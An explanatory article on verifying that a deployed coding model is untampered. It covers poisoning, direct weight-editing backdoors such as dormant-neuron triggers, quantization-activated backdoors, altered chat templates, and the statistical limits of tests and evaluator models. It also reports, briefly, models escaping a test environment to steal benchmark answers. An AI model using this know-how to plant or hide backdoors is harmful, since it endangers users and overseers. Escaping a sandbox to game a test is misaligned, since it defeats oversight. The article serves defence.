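# Checking that a deployed AI model has not been tampered with when the evaluation systems may be compromised

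## What is being checked, and where the evidence can be falsified

A trained large language model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a program loads to turn a prompt into an answer. Seven billion weights at 16 bits each fill about 14 gigabytes. Nobody can tell from reading such a file how the model will behave, so organisations judge models mostly by testing them. They usually use a held-out test, a set of questions that the developer kept out of training so that right answers reflect more than memory. Ordinary software called an evaluation harness sends the questions to the model, collects the answers and computes the share that are right.

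Users interact with the weights only as part of a deployment stack, which also includes the tokenizer that splits text into the pieces a model reads, the operator's prompts, the tools the model can call, the documents it retrieves, the serving software and the filters on its output. A change to any part of the stack can change an answer.

Model integrity is the property that a model and the software around it contain no unauthorised change. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, borrow the term from information security, which also aims to protect confidentiality and availability, and argue that integrity receives the least attention of the three for AI. Outages cost a company revenue, and a published framework covers the theft of weights, but tampering has no equivalent. They divide tampering into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker.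 Sabotage tends to show up in test scores. A subverted model can still score normally, because it may carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a condition chosen by the attacker (the trigger) appears.

Two tools from ordinary software security, hashes and signatures, are used throughout this subject. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key approved a particular hash. Both apply to the bytes of a file and give no information about how the model behaves.

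The running example is a hypothetical firm that serves a 7-billion-parameter coding assistant. The firm deployed the model because it answered 9,000 of 10,000 held-out questions correctly (90%), then learned that an intruder had broken into the server that stored the weights and ran the test. Similar breaches have happened to real companies. According to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers disclosed two intrusions in October 2026, and in the earlier one the attackers reached datasets and partly built models.

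### From training data to a live answer

The earliest point at which an attacker can tamper with a model is its training data. This is called poisoning, and it can be done without access to the firm's machines. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to put a backdoor into models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, a range that includes the firm's assistant. Poisoning public web text is easy to attempt but hard to target, because the attacker cannot know which documents will survive filtering. The smaller datasets used later in training are mostly private, so poisoning them usually takes an insider, who can target the attack better. Either way, the backdoor is in the model file from the start, so the hash matches, the signature is genuine, and the model really did earn its score.

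An intruder can also edit or replace the weights file. Banerjee and Aarne consider crude edits easy to spot, since zeroed weights are visible and random noise raises the model's error sharply compared with the developer's logged checkpoints. They worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and swaps it in. Their confidence about direct edits may be out of date. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) describes a general-purpose language model that was given another model's weights and a plain-language instruction, and wrote a backdoor directly into those weights, in some cases by changing very few of them. A hash check would reveal such an edit only if the hash was recorded beforehand, because the altered file would match a hash recorded afterwards.

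An attacker can also alter the file on its way to the firm. *Sentry* (2025), a proposal for authenticating models as they load, lists interception in transit, tampering on the user's own storage, and compromise of the hub the user downloads from. Some file formats can run code on the machine that opens them, so a malicious file can take over the computer meant to test it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found vulnerabilities in the safe-loading mode of Keras, a machine-learning library, and in the scanner at Hugging Face, the largest public hub for open models. Even a sound scanner looks only for code that runs at loading, so it would miss a conditional behaviour stored in the weights. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that such a behaviour looks like any other capability until its trigger appears.

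An attacker who targets the test might obtain the questions and train the model on them, change the answer key, or control the harness and record any score. *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* (Monroy, 2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models escaped a testing environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for a benchmark's answers.

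The test report is much smaller than the model, often little more than a name, a date and a number, and an attacker can alter it with a text editor. It can also be accurate but attached to the wrong file. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, observe that developers rarely bind their claims about a model to it cryptographically, and propose tying each claim to the hash of the exact file. Without that link, the firm's 90% result could be attributed to any file that currently has the assistant's name, whether or not it was the one tested.

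Operators often convert a model before serving it. The most common conversion is quantization, which rounds each weight to a coarser grid. At 4 bits per weight, this would shrink the firm's 14 gigabytes of weights to roughly 3.5. Many different weights round to the same value. On a grid with steps of 0.1, for example, both 0.26 and 0.34 become 0.3. Two models that behave differently at full precision can therefore become identical after rounding, so testing the original does not establish how the converted version behaves.

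Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, showed that an attacker can exploit this. They altered English-to-Ukrainian translation models that, at full precision, never confused friend with foe in the researchers' tests of military messages. After quantization, the worst of them swapped the two in 85.02% of cases. The researchers caution that the messages were synthetic, which may have made the corruption easier to learn, so the figure is evidence that the attack works but a poor guide to how well it would work on real traffic. How well the corruption survived also varied with the rounding scheme and the model family, so a clean result under one scheme does not clear another. Even legitimate conversion changes the hash, so the served file's hash cannot match the tested file's, and somebody has to vouch for the conversion.

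The last thing to check is the live service, which can give corrupted answers even when the weights are intact. A chat template is a small program that arranges a conversation into the format a model expects. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues changed only the template. Factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when a trigger phrase appeared, with no measurable loss on ordinary inputs. The result held across eighteen models, and Hugging Face's automated scans missed the altered files. One of their examples is close to the firm's own product. It is a downloaded coding assistant whose template contains an instruction to insert credential-stealing code into programs whenever a natural phrase occurs in the task. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), signing and dependency checks rarely cover templates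 and configuration text. *(A)iSpy* (2026) considers another point of attack, a compromised third-party extension to the software that runs the model.

An attacker can change a model's weights in memory without altering any files, so the file on disk still matches its hash while the running model gives different answers. Eclypsium, a hardware-security company, demonstrated this on an Nvidia platform in October 2026. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes a model on the tampered machine telling a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, but it required network access to one of the small management processors in a data-centre server and certain security settings to be off. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections can block them.

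### Three questions behind one score

The "90%" in the firm's report is good evidence that the assistant is sound only if the served model is the one that was tested, the tested model was itself free of tampering, and the report is accurate about the test. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

In a case from November 2026, only the model's identity was at issue. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports a disclosure by Prime Intellect, a company that sells access to open models. An intruder replaced the model behind one of its services with a publicly available copy modified to remove its safety refusals, and left the template, tokenizer and serving configuration unchanged. The account gives no reason to doubt the original model or earlier reports about it. When Prime Intellect tested the substitute on two capability benchmarks,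 the scores were unchanged, so customers could not have detected the swap by repeating those benchmarks. Comparing the loaded weights with a known hash would have revealed it, as long as the comparison ran somewhere the intruder did not control.

If the training data was poisoned, the firm serves exactly the file it tested and reports the score faithfully, but the file was bad from the start. Tan and colleagues say that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors. The report itself can also be falsified. If the assistant got 7,000 questions right and someone changed the reported figure to 9,000, the firm is serving the clean model it tested but relying on it for work it does badly. Hashing the weights would not reveal this, but rerunning the test on a machine with no connection to the first one might.

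### Attack, accident and a dishonest host

Deployed models also change without anyone intending harm. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded its Claude models over several weeks. One bug sent requests to servers configured for a different purpose, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. The company's evaluations did not capture the degradation users were reporting. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers a later episode in its coding product, caused by a lower default effort setting, a caching bug and an instruction to keep answers short. That instruction had passed weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations revealed a 3% drop. The company found that its API and inference layer were unaffected, so hashing the weights would not have detected the problem.

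Anthropic's remedies were more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing on the production systems and tighter review of prompt changes. These are reasonable for accidental faults, because a bug does not adapt to the tests. But an attacker who knows the test can arrange for the altered model to pass it, and more testing of the same kind then helps little. The firm needs evidence from somewhere the attacker could not reach.

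A dishonest host is a harder case because the party running the model also produces the evidence. It holds the keys and logs and can sign whatever it likes. It may only want to save money by serving a cheaper model under the name of the one it promised, a practice known as model substitution. In its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Nothing in the post suggests otherwise, but customers reading it have only the company's word. Checking the claim would require either testing the service from outside or having the host use hardware that reports its own contents even against its owner's wishes. The firm in the example is the victim of a break-in, but its customers have the same difficulty checking on it, as does the firm with its server's owner if it rents the server.

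### The trusted base

Any check depends on something that the checker trusts. Security engineers call this the *trusted computing base (TCB)*, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. For checks on AI models, it makes sense to include people and keys as well, and to call the whole set the trusted base.

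Ken Thompson gave the classic demonstration of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is the program that turns source code into a runnable program. Thompson described one that inserted a backdoor into the login command and the same trick into every new copy of itself. Once that compiler was installed, he could delete all trace of the trick from the source code and the backdoor would persist. Reading the source more carefully would not have helped, because the fault was in the compiler. Checking a hash has the same weakness. The hash is computed by a program that runs on an operating system and a chip, and if any of these has been tampered with, the screen can show the expected hash whatever the file contains.

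Published designs differ in what they trust. *Sentry* allows for a hostile network, hub and disk, but assumes that the people and machines doing the signing and verifying are secure. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) concentrates on tampering during loading and in the processor's memory, and trusts storage systems and model repositories. The second design therefore doesn't account for an intruder on the firm's storage server, and *Sentry* doesn't account for one who rewrites the memory of a running machine. A check moves trust from one place to another but never removes it entirely. Moving it is often worthwhile because a single key in a safe is much easier to guard than a busy server.

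### What the firm still knows

The firm relied on a single server for nearly everything it believed about the model. That server held the weights, ran the harness and wrote the report. If the intruder had full control of it, they could have faked the 90% result, the file on the disk and any hash stored next to that file, so agreement among the three would not be evidence that the model is intact.

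The firm can still use evidence that was stored elsewhere and that the server could not alter. If someone recorded a hash on another system before the break-in, the firm could use a clean machine to check whether the present file is the same as the earlier one, but not whether the earlier one had already been tampered with. An independent copy of the 10,000 questions would allow a fresh test. A report sent off-site before the break-in is still valid as a record of that test, if the firm can date the break-in. The date usually comes from logs, however, and if those were on the same server, the first trace of the intruder in them shows only that the break-in had happened by then.

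Investigators' findings have similar limits. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published days after the July intrusion, stated that the company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls such statements bounded findings, because someone may have had the access to ship an unauthorised package even if none was shipped. The firm may reach a similar finding about its coding assistant, and the reliability of that finding will depend on which records its investigators could read and who else could have written to them. The firm also doesn't know that anything is wrong with the model. Intruders often come for credentials or customer data, and this one may never have opened the weights file.

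## What a held-out accuracy score can detect

Suppose the intruder never saw the 10,000 questions, and the harness sends them to the served model and reports the results accurately. The firm reruns the test and gets 90% again. Even then, many changes to the model could go undetected, because accuracy is an average over questions that resemble ordinary use. A change that affects many of those questions moves the average, but one that affects only rare inputs hardly moves it, however much harm it does on them.

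Any score from a finite test also varies by chance, since another draw of 10,000 questions would be slightly easier or harder. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. For an accuracy of p on n independent questions, it equals √(p(1−p)/n). For the firm, that is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 89.4% to 90.6%. Small tests are far noisier. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

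Suppose the intruder added a backdoor whose trigger appears in one in 10,000 ordinary inputs. If every triggered answer is wrong, accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, from 90% to 89.99%, which is a thirtieth of the standard error. The test contains one triggered question on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none.

The 0.3-point figure may be too low. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that held for the firm, the true figure would be between 0.5 and 0.75 points.

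### Comparing answers one question at a time

The firm can detect much smaller changes if it stored the original model's result on each question where the intruder could not reach it. The choice of questions affects both models' scores in similar ways, so comparing the results question by question cancels most of the noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired comparison wherever it is feasible.

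Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, built such a test at Amazon from a method that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test uses only the flips, which are the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the versions are equally good, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. Say that 100 of the firm's answers flipped, 70 from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, and the score dropped by 0.4 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, that drop is less than one standard error of the difference and means little. But a fair coin gives 70 or more heads in 100 tosses only about 4 times in 100,000, so the paired test leaves little doubt that the model got worse.

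On a suite of 25,282 questions, Kübler and colleagues detected a 0.79-point drop in an 8-billion-parameter model after they reduced the numerical precision of part of its computation. A drop that large would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 trials. They also report detecting a drop of about 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model, but the evidence for it is weaker because one of their three versions of the test did not reach the usual 5% threshold, and their rule raises a flag if any of the three does.

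An unchanged model's marks can vary between runs, which limits how small a change this method can find. When the researchers ran the same model twice with the same command, 1.31% of the marks flipped, and moving it to different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.76%. Rounding errors cause these flips. On the firm's test, 1.31% would be 131 flips. A backdoor that spoiled one question would add one more, and nobody would find it by counting. Someone who read all the changed answers might find it if the triggered answer looked wrong.

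A model can also change a good deal while its accuracy stays the same. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between models and their compressed versions. In 145 of them the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. Scores are also comparable only if both runs use the same scoring software. In a small side experiment, Singh rescored the same model outputs on a set of maths problems, changing only the rule that extracts the final answer, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

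A test with too few questions can miss a real difference between two models. To show that the models are equivalent, the tester has to state in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, then ask enough questions to rule out anything larger. In Singh's formula, the number of questions grows with the rate at which the two models disagree and with the inverse square of the acceptable difference. At the 1.31% flip rate that rounding alone produces, ruling out a difference of 1 percentage point takes about 810 questions. Ruling out a difference of 0.01 percentage points, the effect of the firm's hypothetical backdoor, takes about 8.1 million.

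### What any analysis of the answers could achieve

Accuracy uses very little of what a model writes, so a more sophisticated analysis of the same answers might detect tampering that the score misses. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves limits that apply to every such analysis, whether a simple script or another language model does it.

The limits of a held-out accuracy score depend on how far the altered deployment's outputs differ from the clean one's. For a single question, the *total variation distance* between the two deployments is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of answers. It is 0 if they give every answer with the same probability and 1 if they have no possible answers in common. The output shift, e, is the average of this distance over the test's questions. If a backdoor replaces the answer to one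 question in 100 with one the clean deployment would never give, and changes nothing else, then e = 0.01.

A test's distinguishing advantage is the rate at which it flags the altered deployment minus the rate at which it flags the clean one. With N randomly drawn questions, this advantage is at most N × e. The bound follows from a thought experiment in which the two deployments run side by side and give the same answer as often as their probabilities allow. They differ on one random question with probability e, so the chance that they differ anywhere in N questions is at most N × e. If they never differ, the tester has the same answers from both, and any method of analysis must give the same verdict on both.

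If the firm's trigger occurs in one ordinary input per million, e is at most 0.000001, and 10,000 questions give an advantage of no more than one percentage point. If it occurs once in 10,000 inputs, N × e reaches 1 and the formula no longer rules anything out. Srivastava's *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses a tighter version of the same argument to give a limit of 1 − (1 − e)^N, which is the chance that the test contains at least one triggered question. In this case, the limit is 63%. If e is zero, the advantage is zero however large the test is.

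Su and colleagues also show how many questions are enough when e is above zero. In that case there is some set of question-and-answer pairs that turns up more often with one deployment than with the other, by a margin of at least e. The tester counts how often the set turns up and puts the alarm threshold halfway between the two expected rates. The test goes wrong only if the count is off by more than e/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, puts the probability of that at no more than 2 × exp(−Ne²/2). Setting this equal to a tolerated error d and solving for N gives

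N = (2/e²) × ln(2/d).

For e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, that is 20,000 × ln 40, or about 74,000 questions. For e = 0.0001 and the same d, it is about 740 million.

But the tester needs to know which set to count, and the proof shows that a suitable set exists without giving a way to find it. Accuracy counts the set of answers that the harness marks as correct, which may be the wrong one. If the altered assistant still writes working programs but adds a line that copies the user's data to an outside server, its accuracy might not change, even though nearly every output is different.

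A tester who knows what to look for may need far fewer than 74,000 questions. Suppose the altered assistant adds the data-copying line to one program in 100 and the clean assistant never does. Finding the line in a single program then shows that the assistant was altered, and a tester who asks 299 questions has a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose the firm is most worried about code that steals credentials. It examines the assistant's answers to 10,000 randomly drawn requests and finds no such code. The natural summary is the *rule of three*. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) traces the rule to statistical papers of the early 1980s.

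*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the derivation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the largest failure rate compatible with observing no failures is the p for which this chance equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

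The rule is useful because finding no cases does not show that there are none. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, since a technique may have produced no complications only because few patients have undergone it. The firm's 10,000 clean answers put the rate below 0.03%, but if the assistant handles a million requests a day, that still allows for up to 300 thefts a day.

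Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this difference in scale in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful response, and found that the highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they sampled more queries. They used this trend to forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method seems less suited to backdoors, because its forecasts rely on tested queries that come close to causing a failure, and an attacker can build a trigger that has no effect until it appears in full.

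The rule of three also assumes that future requests come from the same mix as the tested ones. A failure rate depends on both the model and its inputs, so the same assistant can have a different rate for each group of users. Srivastava gives the innocent example of a self-driving car that its makers tested on roads where snow was rare and that somebody then buys in a region where it snows all winter. An attacker can create this kind of mismatch on purpose. Suppose the trigger is the name of an internal software library that only one of the firm's customers uses. The name might appear in one in 100,000 requests overall but in half of that customer's requests, and the assistant would then fail half the time for the people the attacker was targeting. If the attacker can send requests directly, they can choose the failure rate on those requests, and no number of random tests can put a limit on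 it.

Srivastava derives a lower bound on error from this. With the figures above and 10,000 test questions, any method of estimating the customer's failure rate from the answers has an average error of at least 11 percentage points on the clean assistant, the altered one, or both. The calculation assumes that the two assistants behave identically whenever the trigger is absent. A real backdoor may also change some answers to ordinary inputs, which would give the tester more evidence.

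### The number of probes needed to hit a trigger

The *density* of a trigger is the share of test inputs that contain it. If each random probe hits the trigger with probability ρ, the first hit takes 1/ρ probes on average. In Srivastava's example, the density is one in 1,000, so the first hit takes 1,000 probes on average. A 95% chance of a hit requires 2,996 probes, and a 99% chance requires 4,606. The table extends the calculation to rarer triggers.

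| Trigger density | Chance that 10,000 questions include the trigger | Expected probes to the first hit | Probes for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% | 1,000 | 2,996 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 |

A trigger can be much rarer than this. If it is a code of ten random lower-case letters, a tester who knew the format would still have about 141 trillion codes to try. Cryptographic methods can in theory make a trigger infeasible to find by any search.

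In the worst case, choosing each probe in light of the previous answers doesn't help. Srivastava constructs models whose triggers are scattered over the inputs as if at random, so the tester can't use a miss to decide where to look next. With m probes, the chance of a hit is then at most m × ρ, however the tester picks them. He notes that these are worst-case models and that the bounds do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. An attacker who wants a backdoor to work in practice often has to choose a trigger that real users will type, so a tester who guesses the attacker's purpose can concentrate on likely phrases. For the coding assistant, these might include customer names, payment systems and popular libraries. If a tenth of the tester's probes contain the right phrase, the trigger density among the probes is one in ten, whatever it is in ordinary traffic.

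A test input that triggers the hidden behaviour is also useless unless someone recognises the result. If the model writes a program that works but contains a subtle security hole, the harness will mark it as correct.

### An experiment with altered deployments

Su and colleagues tested how often evaluators accept the output of altered deployments. Their benchmark, DIB-Bench (short for deployment-integrity blindness), starts with a clean deployment and changes one component at a time. The six changes were substituting a different model, adding an unauthorised instruction to the system prompt, making a restricted tool look safe, planting instructions in the retrieved documents, changing the software dependencies, and modifying the text after the model had written it. Each deployment handled 120 synthetic tasks, including factual questions, allow-or-deny policy decisions and requests to reveal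 a secret. Running these tasks on all seven deployments, with three pairs of models and three random seeds, produced 7,560 scored examples.

The evaluators were two sets of fixed rules, one standard and one strict, and two language models, Qwen3-8B (which the researchers ran themselves) and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. The table gives the percentage of outputs each evaluator accepted, with the gap between clean and altered deployments added at the bottom.

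| Deployment | Standard rules | Strict rules | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.6 | 85.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Model substituted | 95.2 | 72.4 | 92.9 | 98.6 |
| System prompt altered | 95.3 | 81.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Tool altered | 92.7 | 82.9 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Retrieval altered | 89.0 | 67.0 | 87.7 | 94.6 |
| Dependencies altered | 97.4 | 85.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Output modified afterwards | 61.9 | 49.6 | 62.3 | 77.4 |
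| Average of the six altered | 88.6 | 73.1 | 89.3 | 94.1 |
| Clean minus altered | 9.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 5.6 |

An evaluator helps to find tampering only to the extent that it accepts clean outputs more often than altered ones. In Su and colleagues' tests, that gap was 9.0 percentage points with the standard rules, 10.6 with Qwen3-8B and 5.6 with GPT-5-nano. They conclude that stronger evaluators are blinder to tampering, because acceptance of altered outputs rises from 88.6% with the rules to 89.3% with Qwen3-8B and 94.1% with GPT-5-nano. But both models also accept more clean outputs than the rules do. With so few evaluators, and GPT-5-nano running at its minimal reasoning setting, these figures don't establish a trend.

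The averages also include changes that an evaluator could not catch from outputs alone. The altered dependencies barely changed behaviour, and all four evaluators accepted those outputs at almost exactly the same rate as clean outputs. A judge whose task is to grade answers should accept correct ones. The result therefore shows that grading answers is a poor way to detect changes to a system, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests.

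A more direct experiment supports the narrower claim. The researchers told GPT-5-nano to look for signs that an output came from a system departing from its declared policy. It flagged 54.0% of the clean outputs and 52.6% of those from the deployment with the altered system prompt, so its flags did not help distinguish the two.

Fixed pass marks did little better. With a pass mark of 90%, four of the six altered deployments passed under the standard rules. All six failed under the strict rules, but so did the clean one. An operator with a record of the clean deployment's results could learn more by comparing against that record than by using a pass mark. For example, the altered tool lowered the score by 4.9 points under the standard rules, which is about five standard errors if the 1,080 examples for each deployment are independent. They probably aren't entirely independent, but the drop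 would still be worth investigating.

In a separate experiment, the most relevant one for the firm, Su and colleagues added a malicious instruction to the system prompt. It took effect only when a particular token appeared in the user's input. On the ordinary tasks, which never contained the token, the altered Qwen2.5-7B made the same decisions as the clean version every time. On 58 tasks that did contain it, 81% of its outputs were harmful. For the two other models, the figures were 48% and 100%.

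A perfect match on a finite set of tasks cannot establish that the output shift was zero. The researchers infer that it was, and hence that no amount of testing on such inputs would have detected the change. But if 120 randomly drawn tasks produced no disagreements, the rule of three would still allow a disagreement rate of up to 2.5%. The two deployments could also have worded their answers differently while reaching the same decisions, since the extra instruction was in the prompt on every task. Across all three models the guaranteed match was only 96.6%, so the altered prompt changed some ordinary decisions in at least one of them. The experiment does show that a simple change can pass a suite of this size and do great harm outside it.

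They also report that harm rises with the model's capability. The evidence is limited because it comes from three models, and the two with the lowest figures are similar in size but from different families. Within the Qwen family, the 14-billion-parameter model did follow the hidden instruction more reliably than the 7-billion-parameter one.

### Damage and tampering that scores reveal

A large loss of ability shows up clearly in accuracy scores. When Kübler and colleagues tested a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 57.15% to 17.70%. A bug in the serving software probably caused this, because a spot check of the same file in other software showed a much smaller drop. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes an attack that flips bits in the memory of Nvidia graphics processors and cuts the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. The firm would notice a drop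 of either size with a few hundred questions.

Replacing a model with a much weaker one also tends to show in the score. In DIB-Bench, when a 1.5-billion-parameter model replaced a 7-billion-parameter one, only 38.3% of its outputs passed under the strict rules. Substitutes of similar ability passed, and one scored 100% under the standard rules, where the declared model had scored 92.8%. An unexplained improvement is therefore also a reason to check what is running. To pass a secret and honest test, an intruder has to keep the assistant about as good as it was. That rules out careless edits and much weaker replacements, but not a competent copy with something added.

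Scores can also reveal changes in any behavior the test covers. The modified output in DIB-Bench passed most tasks, but the standard rules accepted none of it on the tasks that involved secrets. The altered tool did worst on the tasks about choosing a tool, where acceptance fell to 64%. The firm's 10,000 questions test only whether the assistant's code is right. The firm could add tasks that give the assistant access to a fake password and check whether it appears in the code, or tasks where a safe and an unsafe library would both work. It should report these results separately, because a hundred failures on such tasks would lower a combined score by only about one percentage point.

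Records of individual answers are worth keeping for the same reason. To save money when testing for general degradation, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions whose marks never change. In ten slightly randomised runs of one model, the marks stayed the same for 5,604 of the 12,032 questions in a large benchmark. A firm that suspects tampering may want to keep these questions, because a new wrong answer to a question that the assistant had always got right is more suspicious than one to a question whose mark already varies between runs.

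## Backdoors and the limits of inspecting weights

A test can expose a backdoor only if one of its questions contains the trigger, and the attacker decides how rare the trigger is. The firm also has the weights file, whose 7 billion numbers must contain any backdoor in the model. Whether anyone can find it depends on how the attacker inserted it and what the firm can compare the file with.

### How a backdoor gets into the weights

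*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of malicious documents needed to poison a model stayed nearly constant as the training data grew. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would put the largest models out of most attackers' reach. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads. The 250 documents mentioned earlier were enough for the largest model, although their share of its data was about 43 times smaller than for the smallest. If a document averages 1,000 tokens, they made up about one millionth of the largest model's data, so an auditor who read its training documents at random would almost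 never find a malicious one.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, needed only ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to poison an open-weight model. The model then reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands on someone else's machine. An intruder could do the same to a stolen copy of the firm's assistant and put the poisoned version back on the server.

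A backdoor's trigger can be a concept instead of a phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, which describes planting the same backdoor in five open models with a small fine-tune for each, also discusses concept triggers. The model recognises the concept from many small cues, so a defender has no fixed string to search for. Concept triggers are harder to train because the model may learn to respond to the wrong cue.

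An attacker can also skip training and edit the weights directly. The most detailed demonstration is Lazarus, a method that Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, developed at Microsoft. Part of each layer in a language model consists of thousands of small units called neurons. If h is the list of numbers that represents the text so far, a neuron in this kind of model adds a(h) × d to the model's running state, where

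a(h) = silu(g·h) × (u·h).

The lists g, u and d are the neuron's weights. The function silu is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so g acts as a gate that controls when the neuron is active. In the last layer, d determines which next tokens the neuron makes more likely. Many neurons hardly affect the model's predictions on ordinary text. Zeng and colleagues rewrote a few of these dormant neurons so that they stay almost inactive until a trigger appears. Each one then forces the model to output a single token of the attacker's command.

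In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model for command-line work, the researchers changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer, using only 23 example sessions to fit the edit. The altered model predicted the full command in 98.8% of sessions that contained the trigger and in none of 2,169 sessions without it. By the rule of three, that puts the accidental rate below about 0.14%. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate with the trigger was 51% with the same amount of data and 83.7% with a hundred times as much. The researchers mostly measured what the model would predict at each step of a recorded session, using a harmless command, so these figures don't show how often a complete attack would succeed. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

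Zeng and colleagues describe the backdoor as "invisible to benchmarks", but their tests were small. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 and the two altered versions completed 37 each. This difference of 4.5 percentage points could easily be chance, since the standard error of a single score is 5.3 points. It could also be a real loss, which a firm with 10,000 questions and the original model's answer to each would notice immediately. The edit does least damage when the attacker has plenty of data to fit it with, but the paper does not establish how small the loss can get on a large test.

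The idea of using dormant neurons came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had directed at the problem in February 2026. An earlier report described a language model that wrote backdoors from a plain-language instruction. Together, these cases suggest that direct edits no longer require much expertise.

### Backdoors that appear only after the test

Some backdoors do nothing in the version of the model that the defender examines, even when the trigger is present. Quantization makes this possible because many full-precision models round to the same compressed model, so an attacker can choose one that behaves well even though the compressed model is harmful. The translation models described earlier are an example. The harmful behaviour appears only after rounding, so both testing and scanning the full-precision file can miss it.

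In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor for image classifiers that works only after the victim adapts the model through prompt learning, a lightweight form of customisation. The user leaves the downloaded model's weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels that, when added to every image, makes the model perform a new task. The attacker simulates this step in advance on similar data and alters the model so that the trigger works only with a learned border. Because the user never changes the weights, the file has the same hash before and after the backdoor becomes active.

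Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes a backdoor that stays inactive until the model is adapted. In one test before adaptation, images containing the trigger produced the attacker's answer 0.10% of the time, the same rate as for a clean model. After adaptation, the rate on standard image tests was close to 99%. Two published scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated all six poisoned models clean. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that forces one answer, and ABS stimulates neurons to see whether any does the same. Neither could succeed before adaptation, because no pattern had that effect yet. MNTD, a classifier trained to recognise tampered models, caught the larger models of one family but missed most of another. A defence that removes suspicious parts of the network suppressed the backdoor but left the model too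 damaged to use.

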